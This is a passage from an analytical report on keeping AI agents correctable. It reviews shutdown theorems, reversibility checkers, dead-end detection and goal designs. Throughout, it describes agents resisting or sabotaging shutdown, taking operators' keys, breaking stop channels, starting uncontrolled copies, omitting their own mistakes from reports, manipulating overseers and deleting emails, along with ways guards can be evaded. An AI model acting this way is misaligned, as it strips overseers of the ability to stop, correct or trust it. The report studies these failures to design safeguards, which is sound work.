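Many small changes can use up most of the margin. If a company applied this theorem after each of ten server updates, the theorem would finally cover only policies within ε/1,024 of the best score. According to the paper, the margin can shrink more slowly if each change is smaller. Someone would still have to confirm after each update that the change was small enough and hadn't created a state in which the agent could play dead.

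The second kind of agent follows a fixed policy, as a language model does once its training has ended. Here the paper bounds how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the environment changes. For a small enough change, the fall is at most the size of the change multiplied by

1/(1 − ρ) × (1 + 1/(1 − ρ)) × the number of shutdown states,

where ρ measures how slowly the agent moves towards shutdown. If the agent has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, ρ is 0.99. With one shutdown state, the multiplier is then 100 × 101 = 10,100, so a total change of 0.00001 in the transition probabilities could reduce the chance of shutdown by up to 10 percentage points. With a 50% chance at each step, the multiplier is only 6. The guarantee is much stronger for agents that shut down quickly, which is another reason to track how long a stop takes.

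For language models, the size of the change also depends on how differently the model represents the inputs it sees in testing and in use. According to the paper, this difference will probably grow as models get better at telling testing from use, which would weaken the guarantee for the most capable models. Under both theorems, an agent that does harm before it shuts down still counts as safe.

### Losing the capacity to learn from correction

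Some agents may eventually change how they learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that such an agent can become impossible to correct without resisting anyone. They call an agent "teachable" if people can still change its beliefs and decisions after any series of permitted changes it makes to itself. They call an agent that loses this capacity "structurally incorrigible".

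Their simplest example is an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. It scores better when it gives the corrections less weight, so it gradually reduces that weight to almost zero. It still accepts every correction and keeps getting better at its task, but the corrections hardly change its behaviour. An agent could also lose the concepts it needs to understand a correction, or adopt a rule that rejects any change that would make it easier to teach. In the maintenance example, the process could stay in state 1 throughout, because none of the three facts describes how the agent learns.

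The evidence so far is thin. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on artificial data, stopping one version early and letting another train more than twice as long. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After both versions received the same limited correction, accuracy on new correction examples rose by 0.50 percentage points in the first and 0.44 in the second. The reported variation was more than 0.3 points for each, so the difference could easily be noise. The classifier also didn't modify itself. Wang and colleagues present the study as an illustration, not as evidence about advanced systems.

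The argument seems sound, but an agent that can't learn from corrections isn't necessarily beyond human control. If the operators can still shut it down and have kept an older version, they can go back to that version even though they can't retrain the current one. Recovery would be much harder if the agent could delete the older versions or had already changed by the time the operators saved them.

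This loss should be fairly easy to measure as it develops, unlike many dead ends. Wang and colleagues suggest regularly giving the agent a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. They also suggest testing whether it can unlearn a chosen behaviour within a fixed number of examples. If a correction that once took 100 examples now takes 1,000, the agent is becoming harder to teach, even if it still passes every test of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues would reject any change an agent makes to itself that lowers its teachability below a set minimum. The program that enforces this limit has to be outside the agent's control, or the agent could remove it.

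## What do existing checks for irreversible actions catch?

Checking before each action whether anyone could undo it is a simpler safeguard than measuring how much control humans still have. Planning researchers study this question as action reversibility, and several systems from 2026 use a version of it to decide when an AI agent may act without asking a person. Their designers mostly wanted to prevent damaging mistakes, such as wrong payments and lost files, and the checks are less effective at keeping the agent stoppable.

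### Reversible in one state and in all of them

An action is reversible in a state if some later sequence of actions leads back to exactly that state. Suppose again that the maintenance agent never returns the key. Starting a copy is then reversible in state 1, because the operators can remove the copy with their key, but not in state 2, where the agent has the key. An action is universally reversible if it is reversible in every state where it is available.

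*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) defines a stronger property, uniform reversibility, in which one fixed "reverse plan" undoes an action whatever state the agent performed it in. This would suit a guard, which could store one reverse plan per action. But if the agent can hand the key back, taking the key is universally but not uniformly reversible. Handing it back undoes the action if the agent took the key from the operators, but if the agent already had the key, taking it changed nothing and handing it back would lead to a new state. The two cases look identical afterwards, so no single plan works for both.

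Checking reversibility is computationally hard. In *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) studied actions with several possible outcomes. Deciding whether an undo might succeed is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. Deciding whether some policy is certain to undo the action on fair runs is EXPTIME-complete, so every general method takes exponential time on the hardest tasks. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some of the checks are undecidable for general rules such as "take the key of server *x*", so no program can answer them in every case.

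An action may also be possible to undo, but at too high a cost. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) therefore ask whether an action can be undone within a budget. In their example, a shopping agent can always undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1. Undoing an order costs at least 12 if the item has shipped, because the agent has to return it (10), search again (1) and put it back in the cart (1). Putting it back in the cart may fail any number of times, so the cost has no upper limit. They suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action whose undo cost has no acceptable limit.

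They tested their method on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems:

| Result | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Undo certain, with a limit on its cost | 383 |
| Undo certain on fair runs, but no limit found | 506 |
| Undo possible, but no guarantee found | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| No answer | 813 |

No search ran out of time, so the 813 gaps come from the tests themselves, which are sound but incomplete. An agent that asked a person whenever it lacked a limit would do so for 80% of these actions.

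### POLAR: looking for an undo before each call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, put a gate between customer-service agents and their tools. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance how to undo it:

| Type of entry | Example | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another tool reverses it exactly | none in the airline tests | up to 1 |
| It can reverse itself under some condition | changing the bags on a booking | up to 1, or 0 if the condition fails |
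| Another tool makes up for it at a loss | changing flights and paying the fare difference | lower for larger losses |
| It uses something up for good | spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | emailing a certificate, handing the customer to a human | 0 |

Before a call runs, POLAR looks up an undo for each step, starting with the latest, and checks any conditions against the current database. The sequence of undos gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80. The 979 sequences it approved had only four different scores, so the score works much like a label. POLAR neither tries out the undo nor simulates the state after the call, so an approved undo may still fail.

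Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer conversations with an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They used six language models and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, company and safeguard. The average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for the strongest. At the shop, one model's reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21, perhaps because POLAR kept refusing returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to request.

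The search for an undo may not explain the gains. One variant accepted only exact inverses, and because the airline has none, the variant blocked practically every call that would change anything. It still raised the reward by 0.087, about as much as the full version's 0.080. The reward also measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, and nobody checked how many of the 1,745 blocked calls were harmful.

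The score for handing a customer to a human is a problem for oversight. The handover counts as an outside effect that no tool can reverse, so it scores 0, and a gate that refuses everything below 0.80 would refuse it, even though a handover is one way a person takes control from an agent. The maintenance example shows the same problem more clearly. If the agent can hand the key back, the operators and the agent together can get from any of the eight states to any other, so all the agent's moves are reversible. The only irreversible action in the model is the operators' "stop everything".

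### Reversibility Classes: declaring what can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose that each tool should come with a declared class, which can also depend on the details of the call:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | no effect | act freely |
| R1 | exact restoration is possible | act, then notify |
| R2 | a further action leads to an acceptable state at a bounded cost | ask, or use an approved budget |
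| R3 | recovery needs a person or an outside process, or the action changes access, credentials or availability | ask every time |
| R4 | nobody can undo or make up for the effect | never act alone |

R1 requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Tools with no record and no trusted description get R4.

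Waghmare and Sufi drafted records for 536 tools with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 that received a rating, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The review wasn't independent, but it suggests the classes depend heavily on judgement, for example about who might have seen a change.

They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see when a guard based on the classes would have required approval. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could link it to a particular action. The guard would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a simple rule that requires approval for writing but not for reading would have done so before 18. The guard covers the other 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required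 approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run for each.

Their recovery experiments show that an undo can erase later changes. Git, a program that tracks versions of files, has a documented way to undo a commit, which is a saved set of changes. When a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, this undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Restoring a saved copy of a file likewise erased any later edits. *DART* (2026) similarly distinguishes rollbacks that are mechanically possible from those that are also semantically valid. An undo of this kind could also reverse a fix made by the agent's overseers. If the operators replace a stolen key in a configuration file and the agent then restores its saved copy, the stolen key works again.

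The classes would catch some of the maintenance agent's dangerous actions. Taking the key changes credentials and breaking the channel changes availability, so both are R3 and the agent has to ask first. But starting a copy might be R1 if the agent can end the copy itself. Suppose the agent asks for the key in state 1. A person might reasonably agree, because the operators can still stop the agent without the key. The agent then starts a copy without asking, which puts the process in state 7, where the operators can do nothing.

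### Rolling back when the user changes their mind

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, look at the problem from the user's side. A user may want to change the instructions while an agent is working, and how well the agent can adapt depends on what it has already done. They sort actions into four classes:

- "Idempotent" actions change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
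- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file that the agent can delete.
- Compensable actions have no inverse but do have a remedy, such as sending a correction after an email.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much.

By definition, an earlier compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions has an unavoidable cost, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy them fully. The rule for how far to go back is more useful. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates for everything from that point on, and makes a new plan. Zhai and colleagues prove that this minimises the total cost if going back further never costs less and reversible actions never cause a conflict.

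They tested the rule on simulated tasks such as planning an event, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. The user changed the instructions just after the agent's first action that it couldn't exactly undo, and a separate instance of a DeepSeek model scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
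| Undo everything possible and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Carry on with the new instructions | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Rolling back gave about the same quality as restarting and wasted far less work. But with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, rolling back scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the user (2.08), while restarting scored 2.48. Zhai and colleagues attribute such results to weaker models having trouble making a new plan after a rollback.

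The rule can miss actions that weaken oversight. Taking the key is reversible, so the search for conflicts skips it. If the operators ask for the key back, the rule rolls nothing back, and they get the key only if the agent's new plan includes returning it. The method also depends on the request reaching the agent, through a channel that the maintenance agent can break.

Other designs use similar classes. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical programs, shows the user which steps a rollback can't undo. *MemTX* (2026) gates irreversible tools but deliberately not reversible ones, so it would not stop an agent from taking a key that it could return.

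A reversible action may also stay in place because nobody undoes it. In one case from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent logged into a company chat as an administrator was supposed to ask a colleague a question. It gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and waited until the run ended. Nobody changed the name back. The same paper reports that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that undoing outside effects was rarer still.

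### Irreversible effects and uncorrectable agents

An action can have an irreversible effect without making the agent any harder to stop. Nobody can unsend a message, but the operators can still stop the agent that sent it. The agent that deleted more than 200 emails did permanent damage, and its user stopped it soon afterwards. Conversely, each step towards an uncorrectable state may be reversible, as long as the agent is the only one who can reverse it. All four combinations are possible:

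| | Someone could reverse the effect | Nobody could reverse the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators can still stop the agent | The agent edits a draft. | The agent sends an email. |
| Operators can't stop the agent | The agent takes the key while the channel is broken. | The agent destroys the only key while the channel is broken. |

Irreversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for humans to lose the ability to correct an agent. A gate that blocks irreversible actions would stop the email but let the agent take the key.

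The two ideas are more closely related if the test specifies who has to perform the undo. The table shows what a guard would do in the maintenance example if it blocked every move that the named party couldn't reverse alone:

| Who must be able to reverse the move | What the guard blocks | States the agent can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators and agent together | nothing | all eight |
| The agent | breaking the channel, starting a copy | 1 and 2 |
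| The agent, if it can also repair the channel and end copies | nothing | all eight |
| The operators | taking the key | 1, 3, 4 and 5 |

In the second row, the agent stays correctable only because the model happens to include no action that repairs the channel or removes a copy. A more capable agent could reverse more of its own moves, so the guard would allow more of them and protect the operators less. This is a serious weakness in any scheme that, like R1, judges reversibility by what the agent can restore.

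The last row gives a guarantee if the agent is passive once correction begins. The operators can stop the agent in state 1. If they can reverse every move it makes, they can undo its moves one at a time until they reach state 1 again, and then stop it. The guarantee doesn't hold if the agent resists correction.

This guard is also stricter than necessary, because the operators can often stop the agent without restoring the earlier state.

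### What a checker for correction would need

A checker can protect only what its description of the state includes. To protect humans' ability to correct an agent, the description must include at least which stop channels work, who holds which access rights, and how many copies of the agent are running and where. POLAR keeps a list of current facts about bookings and customers, and could hold these facts in the same form. But it builds the list from a database and the agent's recorded tool calls, so it would miss a copy that a script had started or a channel that had failed by itself. The checker would need to test the channels and count the copies directly, from a machine the agent can't control.

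It would also have to test what the overseers can do without the agent's help. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme requires someone to declare whose authority counts when judging whether an action can be undone. Naming the overseers instead of the agent would change the format only slightly, but someone would have to review every record again.

The checker also can't judge each call by itself, since taking the key is harmless in state 1 and decisive in state 3. The guard in the replay experiment already takes earlier calls into account in one case. Once an agent has read data, the guard rates any call that could send data out as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. A similar rule could rate starting a copy as R3 once the agent holds a key. Writing such rules by hand for every combination would soon be impractical, so it seems better to have a planner confirm that the overseers could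 still stop the agent after the call.

Canonaco and colleagues' budgets would be useful here too, as limits on the overseers' time. For example, a company might allow an action only if its staff could still stop the agent within ten minutes in the worst case. The checker should never block calls that hand control to a person, even though nobody can undo those calls.

A checker like this would have let the agent delete all those emails, because the user could still use her computer to stop the agent. A company that wants to prevent such damage would need a separate check for irreversible effects.

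## Would forbidding these states make an agent accept correction?

Suppose a company builds such a checker and uses it to keep the maintenance agent in states 1 and 2, where the stop channel works and no second copy is running. The operators can then stop the agent at any time. But the agent also writes the daily server report. If it leaves out its own mistakes, the operators see no reason to stop it, so the stop channel is of little use.

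### Warning, blocking and training

A company can use a dead-end detector to warn operators, block the agent's moves, or train the agent to avoid the states the detector reports.

Warnings work whatever the agent wants, as long as it can't falsify the facts the detector reads and operators can respond in time. If the agent opposes correction, a warning in state 3 comes too late.

Blocking also works whatever the agent wants, but only if every action passes through the guard and the guard's model includes every way humans could lose control. An agent that wants to avoid correction has a reason to look for one that the model leaves out.

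Training might cover ways of escaping correction that nobody listed, because an agent that cares about staying correctable would avoid those too. Thornley doubts that developers could rely on this. For example, they might penalise an agent for blocking a person's path to the shutdown button until it stops doing so. But the agent may have learned only to leave the path clear, and might still mislead the person, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. Or it may have learned to care about staying correctable, but too weakly to resist a bigger opportunity than any it met in training.

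Written instructions seem even less reliable. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when the researchers moved this instruction to the system prompt, which takes priority over user messages.

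If developers penalise the agent whenever the system is in an uncorrectable state, the agent has a reason to prevent other people from causing one. It might lock the operators out of the channel's settings so that they can't break the channel by mistake. A rule against the agent's own moves into such states doesn't create this incentive.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking for as long as possible. It can steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to shut down. If the user does ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on. They define three conditions that together rule out both kinds of behaviour:

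- Obedience: the agent and any sub-agents shut down if the human asks. Formally, *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, where *H* = 0 is the request and *S* = 0 is the shutdown. The "do" means that this must hold even in situations where the human wouldn't actually ask.
- Vigilance: the human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, shutting down has a higher expected value for them than letting the agent continue.
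- Caution: the expected value of shutting the agent down is at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome for the human.

Vigilance describes the human, but the agent has to ensure it, for example by not hiding what it plans to do.

Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent meets all three conditions, the human is, on average, no worse off than neutral. When shutting down is the better choice, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, letting the agent continue is at least as good, so the human does at least as well as under shutdown whether or not they ask for it. The human therefore does at least as well as if they always shut the agent down, and caution ensures that always shutting it down has an average value of at least zero.

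If the stop command works as the model assumes, keeping the maintenance agent in states 1 and 2 ensures that it obeys. This doesn't ensure that people stay vigilant, and they may fail to use a switch even when nobody is misleading them. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

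Forbidding these states doesn't ensure that the agent is cautious either. Suppose the agent converts all the company's backups to a format that only it can read. Stopping the agent would then mean losing the backups, so even vigilant operators might decide to leave it running. The process is still in state 1, even though the agent has made itself indispensable.

An agent with benign goals might do this too. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that is certain of its goal and sees no value in being corrected. Any chance that people will override it lowers its expected success. If its goal is human welfare, it has a strong reason not to kill its overseers, but much less reason not to manipulate them. Suppose it adds up the welfare of ten million people, ten of whom control the switch. Even if manipulation destroyed all the welfare of those ten, the total would fall by only about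 a millionth, so a slightly larger gain elsewhere would outweigh it. The overseers would keep their veto but never use it. Clark's result depends on the harm being limited to the overseers, and it reverses if the agent is unsure of its goal and expects human corrections to be informative.

Even together, the three conditions allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt mention an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might let it continue because the benefit outweighs the harm.

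### Why ordinary preferences are enough

Thornley's three theorems explain why a useful agent would often try to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if it does nothing. It could lower the chance to 10% by interfering, or raise it to 90% by provoking someone to press the button. The first theorem implies that the agent will interfere if it prefers to stay on, and will provoke someone to press the button if it prefers to be off.

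The conditions are fairly weak. The agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of the outcomes it prefers, and doesn't mind manipulating the button in itself. Its preferences are transitive, and how it ranks two options doesn't depend on what else is available. It also doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes it considers equally good.

This result doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't care about the button, but the second theorem shows that such indifference is rare. Suppose an agent looks for facts and can find between zero and five of them, in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to the short run with three. By the same reasoning, each short run can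 tie with at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and at most six can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

An agent usually has to give something up to interfere with a shutdown, but by the third theorem a patient agent is sometimes willing to do so. If the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it would also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 tomorrow. More patient agents would give up more. A guard that blocks the easy ways of interfering may therefore lead a patient agent to look for others, such as persuading the operators.

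The last two theorems assume that the agent can rank any two options, either preferring one or ranking them as equal. Thornley has been exploring agents that can't always do this. Such an agent might have no preference between a long run and a short one, even after a small improvement to one of them. If it had ranked the two as equal, the small improvement would have made it prefer the improved one.

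### Why a fixed utility function fails

A related problem arises with agents whose utility depends only on outcomes. Suppose the maintenance agent can do one of three jobs: backing up files, installing updates or checking logs. The operators may assign it any of these, but it can disable their ability to correct it and choose the job itself. Its utility function depends only on which job it finally does.

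If the operators choose backups, an agent that accepts the correction gets *u*(backups), while one that refuses gets the largest of *u*(backups), *u*(updates) and *u*(logs). Accepting is therefore never better than refusing, and it is equally good only if no other job has a higher utility than backups. For the agent to tolerate all three possible corrections, all three jobs must have the same utility, which means the agent has no preference among them.

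If the agent's utility function ranked every outcome with a correction above every outcome without one, the agent would strictly prefer to accept correction. But it would also have a reason to provoke a correction when the operators weren't planning one. A single ranking of outcomes can't produce the right behaviour in both situations.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down. A weak agent can't shut itself down, so it does useful work as its next-best option. An agent strong enough to escape its restrictions would shut itself down instead. Conitzer warns that it mustn't do this "by blowing up the world". Less drastic versions of this problem also seem likely, such as an agent frightening people into shutting it down.

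The argument about outcomes doesn't rule out a guard, because a guard removes the option of disabling correction without changing the agent's ranking. The argument also doesn't apply to attainable utility preservation, because its penalty depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent that is unsure what people want may have a reason to let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act at once, turn itself off, or ask a human, who may turn it off. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 points of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and turning off is worth 0. If the human knows which case applies and allows only the helpful action, asking is worth 6 points on average.

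The agent loses this reason to ask when it is confident and thinks people make mistakes. If it is 99% sure that the action helps, and the human gives the wrong answer one time in ten, acting without asking is worth 9.8 points and asking first is worth only 8.9. The agent would then act without asking, even if its confidence came from a programming error.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm such an error can do. In one game, a safe action is always worth 1 point to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 points or −50, depending on the human's preferences, which the agent has to learn. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent value the −50 outcome at 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The error does harm in 5% of all games, for an average loss of 2.5 points per game, which exceeds the maximum gain of 2. Adding a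 shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores it.

The result improves if the programmers hard-code the agent to obey. The human asks for the safe action and orders a shutdown if the agent does something else, which gives an average of 0.9 points. But if the agent can take a route that prevents the human from ordering a shutdown, the faulty agent takes it and the average becomes negative again. A dead-end prohibition would help in this case, because a guard could block that route without any information about the human's preferences. Carey argues for agents that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, and a guard could be part of that module.

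### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi instead gives the agent separate objectives in a fixed order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects and, last, do its task well. Each objective has a weight, and the weights must differ enough that a lower objective never outweighs a higher one.

Suppose the weights are 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, so with a weight of 10, an agent that doesn't wait loses 20 points. It could gain at most 18 points from the other four objectives: 5 for the switch, 8 for truthfulness, 3 for low impact and 2 for the task. It therefore always waits, even if it is confident or thinks the human makes mistakes. This works only because the task score has a limit. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues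 that no finite penalty for disobedience is enough if the possible gains are unlimited.

Nayebi also allows for agents that have learned their objectives imperfectly. With these weights, suppose the agent's total score is wrong by at most 0.01 points and its plan is within 0.01 of the best. His bound on the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has a harmful side effect in a single round is then about 7% at best. This is a weak guarantee, given how small the errors are.

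An agent can meet Nayebi's standard of corrigibility and still do harm, for example if a careless operator approves everything it proposes. He proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent, and he has to assume vigilance and caution to get both. The truthfulness objective helps with vigilance, but it penalises only false statements, so the maintenance agent that leaves its mistakes out of the daily report would still receive the full score.

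The version of the theorem for many rounds has a more serious limit. It covers agents that start copies of themselves, provided that the copies inherit the same objectives. But it requires each safety margin, meaning the amount by which a higher objective outweighs the lower ones, to exceed

2*B*γ/(1 − γ),

where *B* is at least the sum of the four safety weights and γ is the discount factor. The margin for low impact can't be larger than that objective's own weight, *w*. Since this is the smallest of the four safety weights, their sum is more than 4*w*. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent gives a reward two steps away about 1% of its full value or less. It would be too short-sighted for most maintenance work, which is the conflict between patience and control that Thornley describes.

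### A goal that accepts changes

*Corrigibility Transformation* separates long-term planning from the incentive to avoid correction. The method calculates how valuable each action would be under the original goal if the agent could refuse any correction without penalty and did so. The agent receives that value as an immediate reward, plus a small bonus if it accepts corrections. The value reflects the action's long-term effects, but the agent maximises only the immediate reward.

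Suppose a job is worth 10 points to the agent, breaking the stop channel costs 1 point, and the operators are about to stop it. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the channel alone and refuse correction | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the channel alone and accept correction | 0 | 10.1 |
| Break the channel and refuse correction | 9 | 9 |
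| Break the channel and accept correction | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent refuses corrections under its original goal, and would break the correction channel if it couldn't refuse. Under the transformed goal, it accepts corrections and leaves the channel alone. The paper proves that, until a correction arrives, the agent does its work as well as it did under the original goal, provided the world doesn't respond differently to an agent with the new goal. An extension covers agents that the original agent creates, but it requires a way to identify them and a way for their creator to refuse corrections on their behalf.

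The paper tests the method on two small grids, comparing it with an ordinary learner and several alternatives. In the first grid, the agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down, and it was supposed to disable only those without proper authority to do so. The transformed agent usually did this, while the others almost never did.

On the second grid, the agent collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. The transformed agent came closest to the behaviour of an agent trained without changes of goal. An agent with a large bonus for being corrected did nearly as well, but it often ignored ripe fruit beside it and went to get itself corrected. The 2026 version adds tests on language models that wrote code and had the transformed goal in their prompt. The models accepted shutdowns and changes of goal, and still performed well when nobody corrected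 them.

However, the transformed agent has no reason to protect the stop channel, because the calculation assumes that the agent can ignore any command the channel carries. If breaking the channel saved time and made the job worth 11 points, the agent would break it. The paper acknowledges part of this problem and advises making the channel hard to disrupt. The transformation removes the agent's motive to escape correction, and a dead-end prohibition would complement it well by preventing the agent from destroying the channel for some other reason.

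### When stopping does harm

Some agents may be dangerous to stop. Perez compares AI to a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so operators have to shut the process down in a set order. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that runs an electricity network. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that switching off one system may not stop a process that has spread to others.

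In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates a country's energy diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. The operators can stop the agent, but the plants take days to recover and people have no other supply in the meantime. Stopping the agent doesn't cause the shortage, but it happens too late to prevent it. A detector whose only goal is "stopped" would never raise an alarm.

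A better goal would be "stopped, with essential services running". For the maintenance agent, this adds a fourth fact, such as "the staff can run the servers without the agent". Then, if the agent makes the backups unreadable to anyone else, the resulting state may be a dead end for a safe stop, even though the channel still works. This covers part of Carey and Everitt's caution condition, but someone has to decide in advance which services are essential.

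Obeying too readily can also do harm. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights at the request of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Only the overseers need to be able to correct the agent, so the model should include who can send a stop command.

A broad prohibition also blocks useful work, as the strictest guard in the example does. Thornley points out that if agents that are easy to shut down aren't useful, some developers may choose useful ones that are hard to shut down. Guards that block too much work might lead developers to make the same choice.

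### How much of corrigibility does this cover?

The table applies the five properties that Soares and colleagues wanted to an agent whose guard blocks every move into an uncorrectable state:

| Property | What the guard provides | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down when someone presses the button | a working path for the command | whether the agent obeys, if stopping depends on its cooperation |
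| Don't prevent the press | protection for channels and access rights | deception, persuasion and making itself indispensable |
| Don't provoke the press | nothing | misbehaving to get shut down |
| Create only agents that obey shutdown commands | limits on copies that the overseers can't stop | helpers that the model doesn't include |
| Otherwise pursue the task | freedom to make any permitted move | useful work that the guard blocks |

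The guard covers mainly the physical side of obedience. Carey and Everitt describe an algorithm that would cover more by having the agent pursue its task subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of what is good for the human, so the designers would need to know the human's true utility function. If they knew it, they would have much less need to correct the agent. Obedience and a dead-end prohibition avoid this problem because they depend on facts such as who holds a key.

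Vigilance needs separate measures. The operators should get information about the servers from a source that the agent can't edit, and someone should have the job of deciding when to stop the agent. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm that Perez surveyed, nobody stopped the system. For harms such as fraud and deepfakes, stopping the system was often technically possible, but nobody had clear authority to order it.

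## How far can a detector be trusted?

A detector can fail because the calculation is too hard to finish, or because the model it uses is wrong. More computing power helps only with the calculation.

### How hard is the calculation?

A program that can list every state can easily find the uncorrectable ones, but listing them soon becomes impractical as the number of facts needed to describe a state grows. For tasks described by facts and actions, Hoffmann and Nebel proved that deciding whether there are any dead ends is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Every known general method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

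The proof takes any planning task and adds a reset, an action that is always available and restores the starting state. If the original task has a plan, the new task has no dead ends, because the planner can always reset and follow that plan. If the original task has no plan, the starting state is a dead end. A fast test for dead ends would therefore quickly determine whether any planning task has a plan.

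The same construction suggests giving the operators a reset that always works and a tested way to stop the agent once it is in the starting state, so that nobody needs to search for dead ends. In the maintenance example, a reset to state 1 would let the operators correct a passive agent from all eight states. An opposing agent could break the channel right after the reset, so the reset would have to halt the agent as well.

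| Setting | Difficulty of finding dead ends |
| --- | --- |
| The program can list all states | time roughly proportional to the number of possible moves |
| Facts and actions, one planner | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with an opponent or chance outcomes | EXPTIME-complete |
| The same, with hidden information too | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| Numbers without limits, or arbitrary programs with no time limit | undecidable |

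The two results for opponents and hidden information are standard, and Jussi Rintanen brought them together in 2004. Hidden information makes the problem harder because operators who can't see whether a copy is running must plan for every set of states they might be in. Eight states form 255 such sets. With thirty facts, the number of sets has more than 300 million digits.

Wang and Abdulaziz note that planning becomes undecidable if the model contains numbers that can grow without limit, such as a count of the agent's copies, because such counters let a planning task simulate any computer program. Their system avoids this by working out limits for the numbers in advance. For copies, the number of machines the agent can reach would be a natural limit.

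These results describe the worst cases, and a particular company's servers may be a much easier case. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that almost none of the test domains of their time were particularly hard.

The worst case also explains why some certificates have to be very long. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. If every unsolvable task had such a certificate, whatever its format, unsolvability would be in NP. Since unsolvability is PSPACE-complete, every problem in PSPACE would then be in NP too, which most computer scientists doubt. Plans can be just as long. For example, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs takes more than a billion moves.

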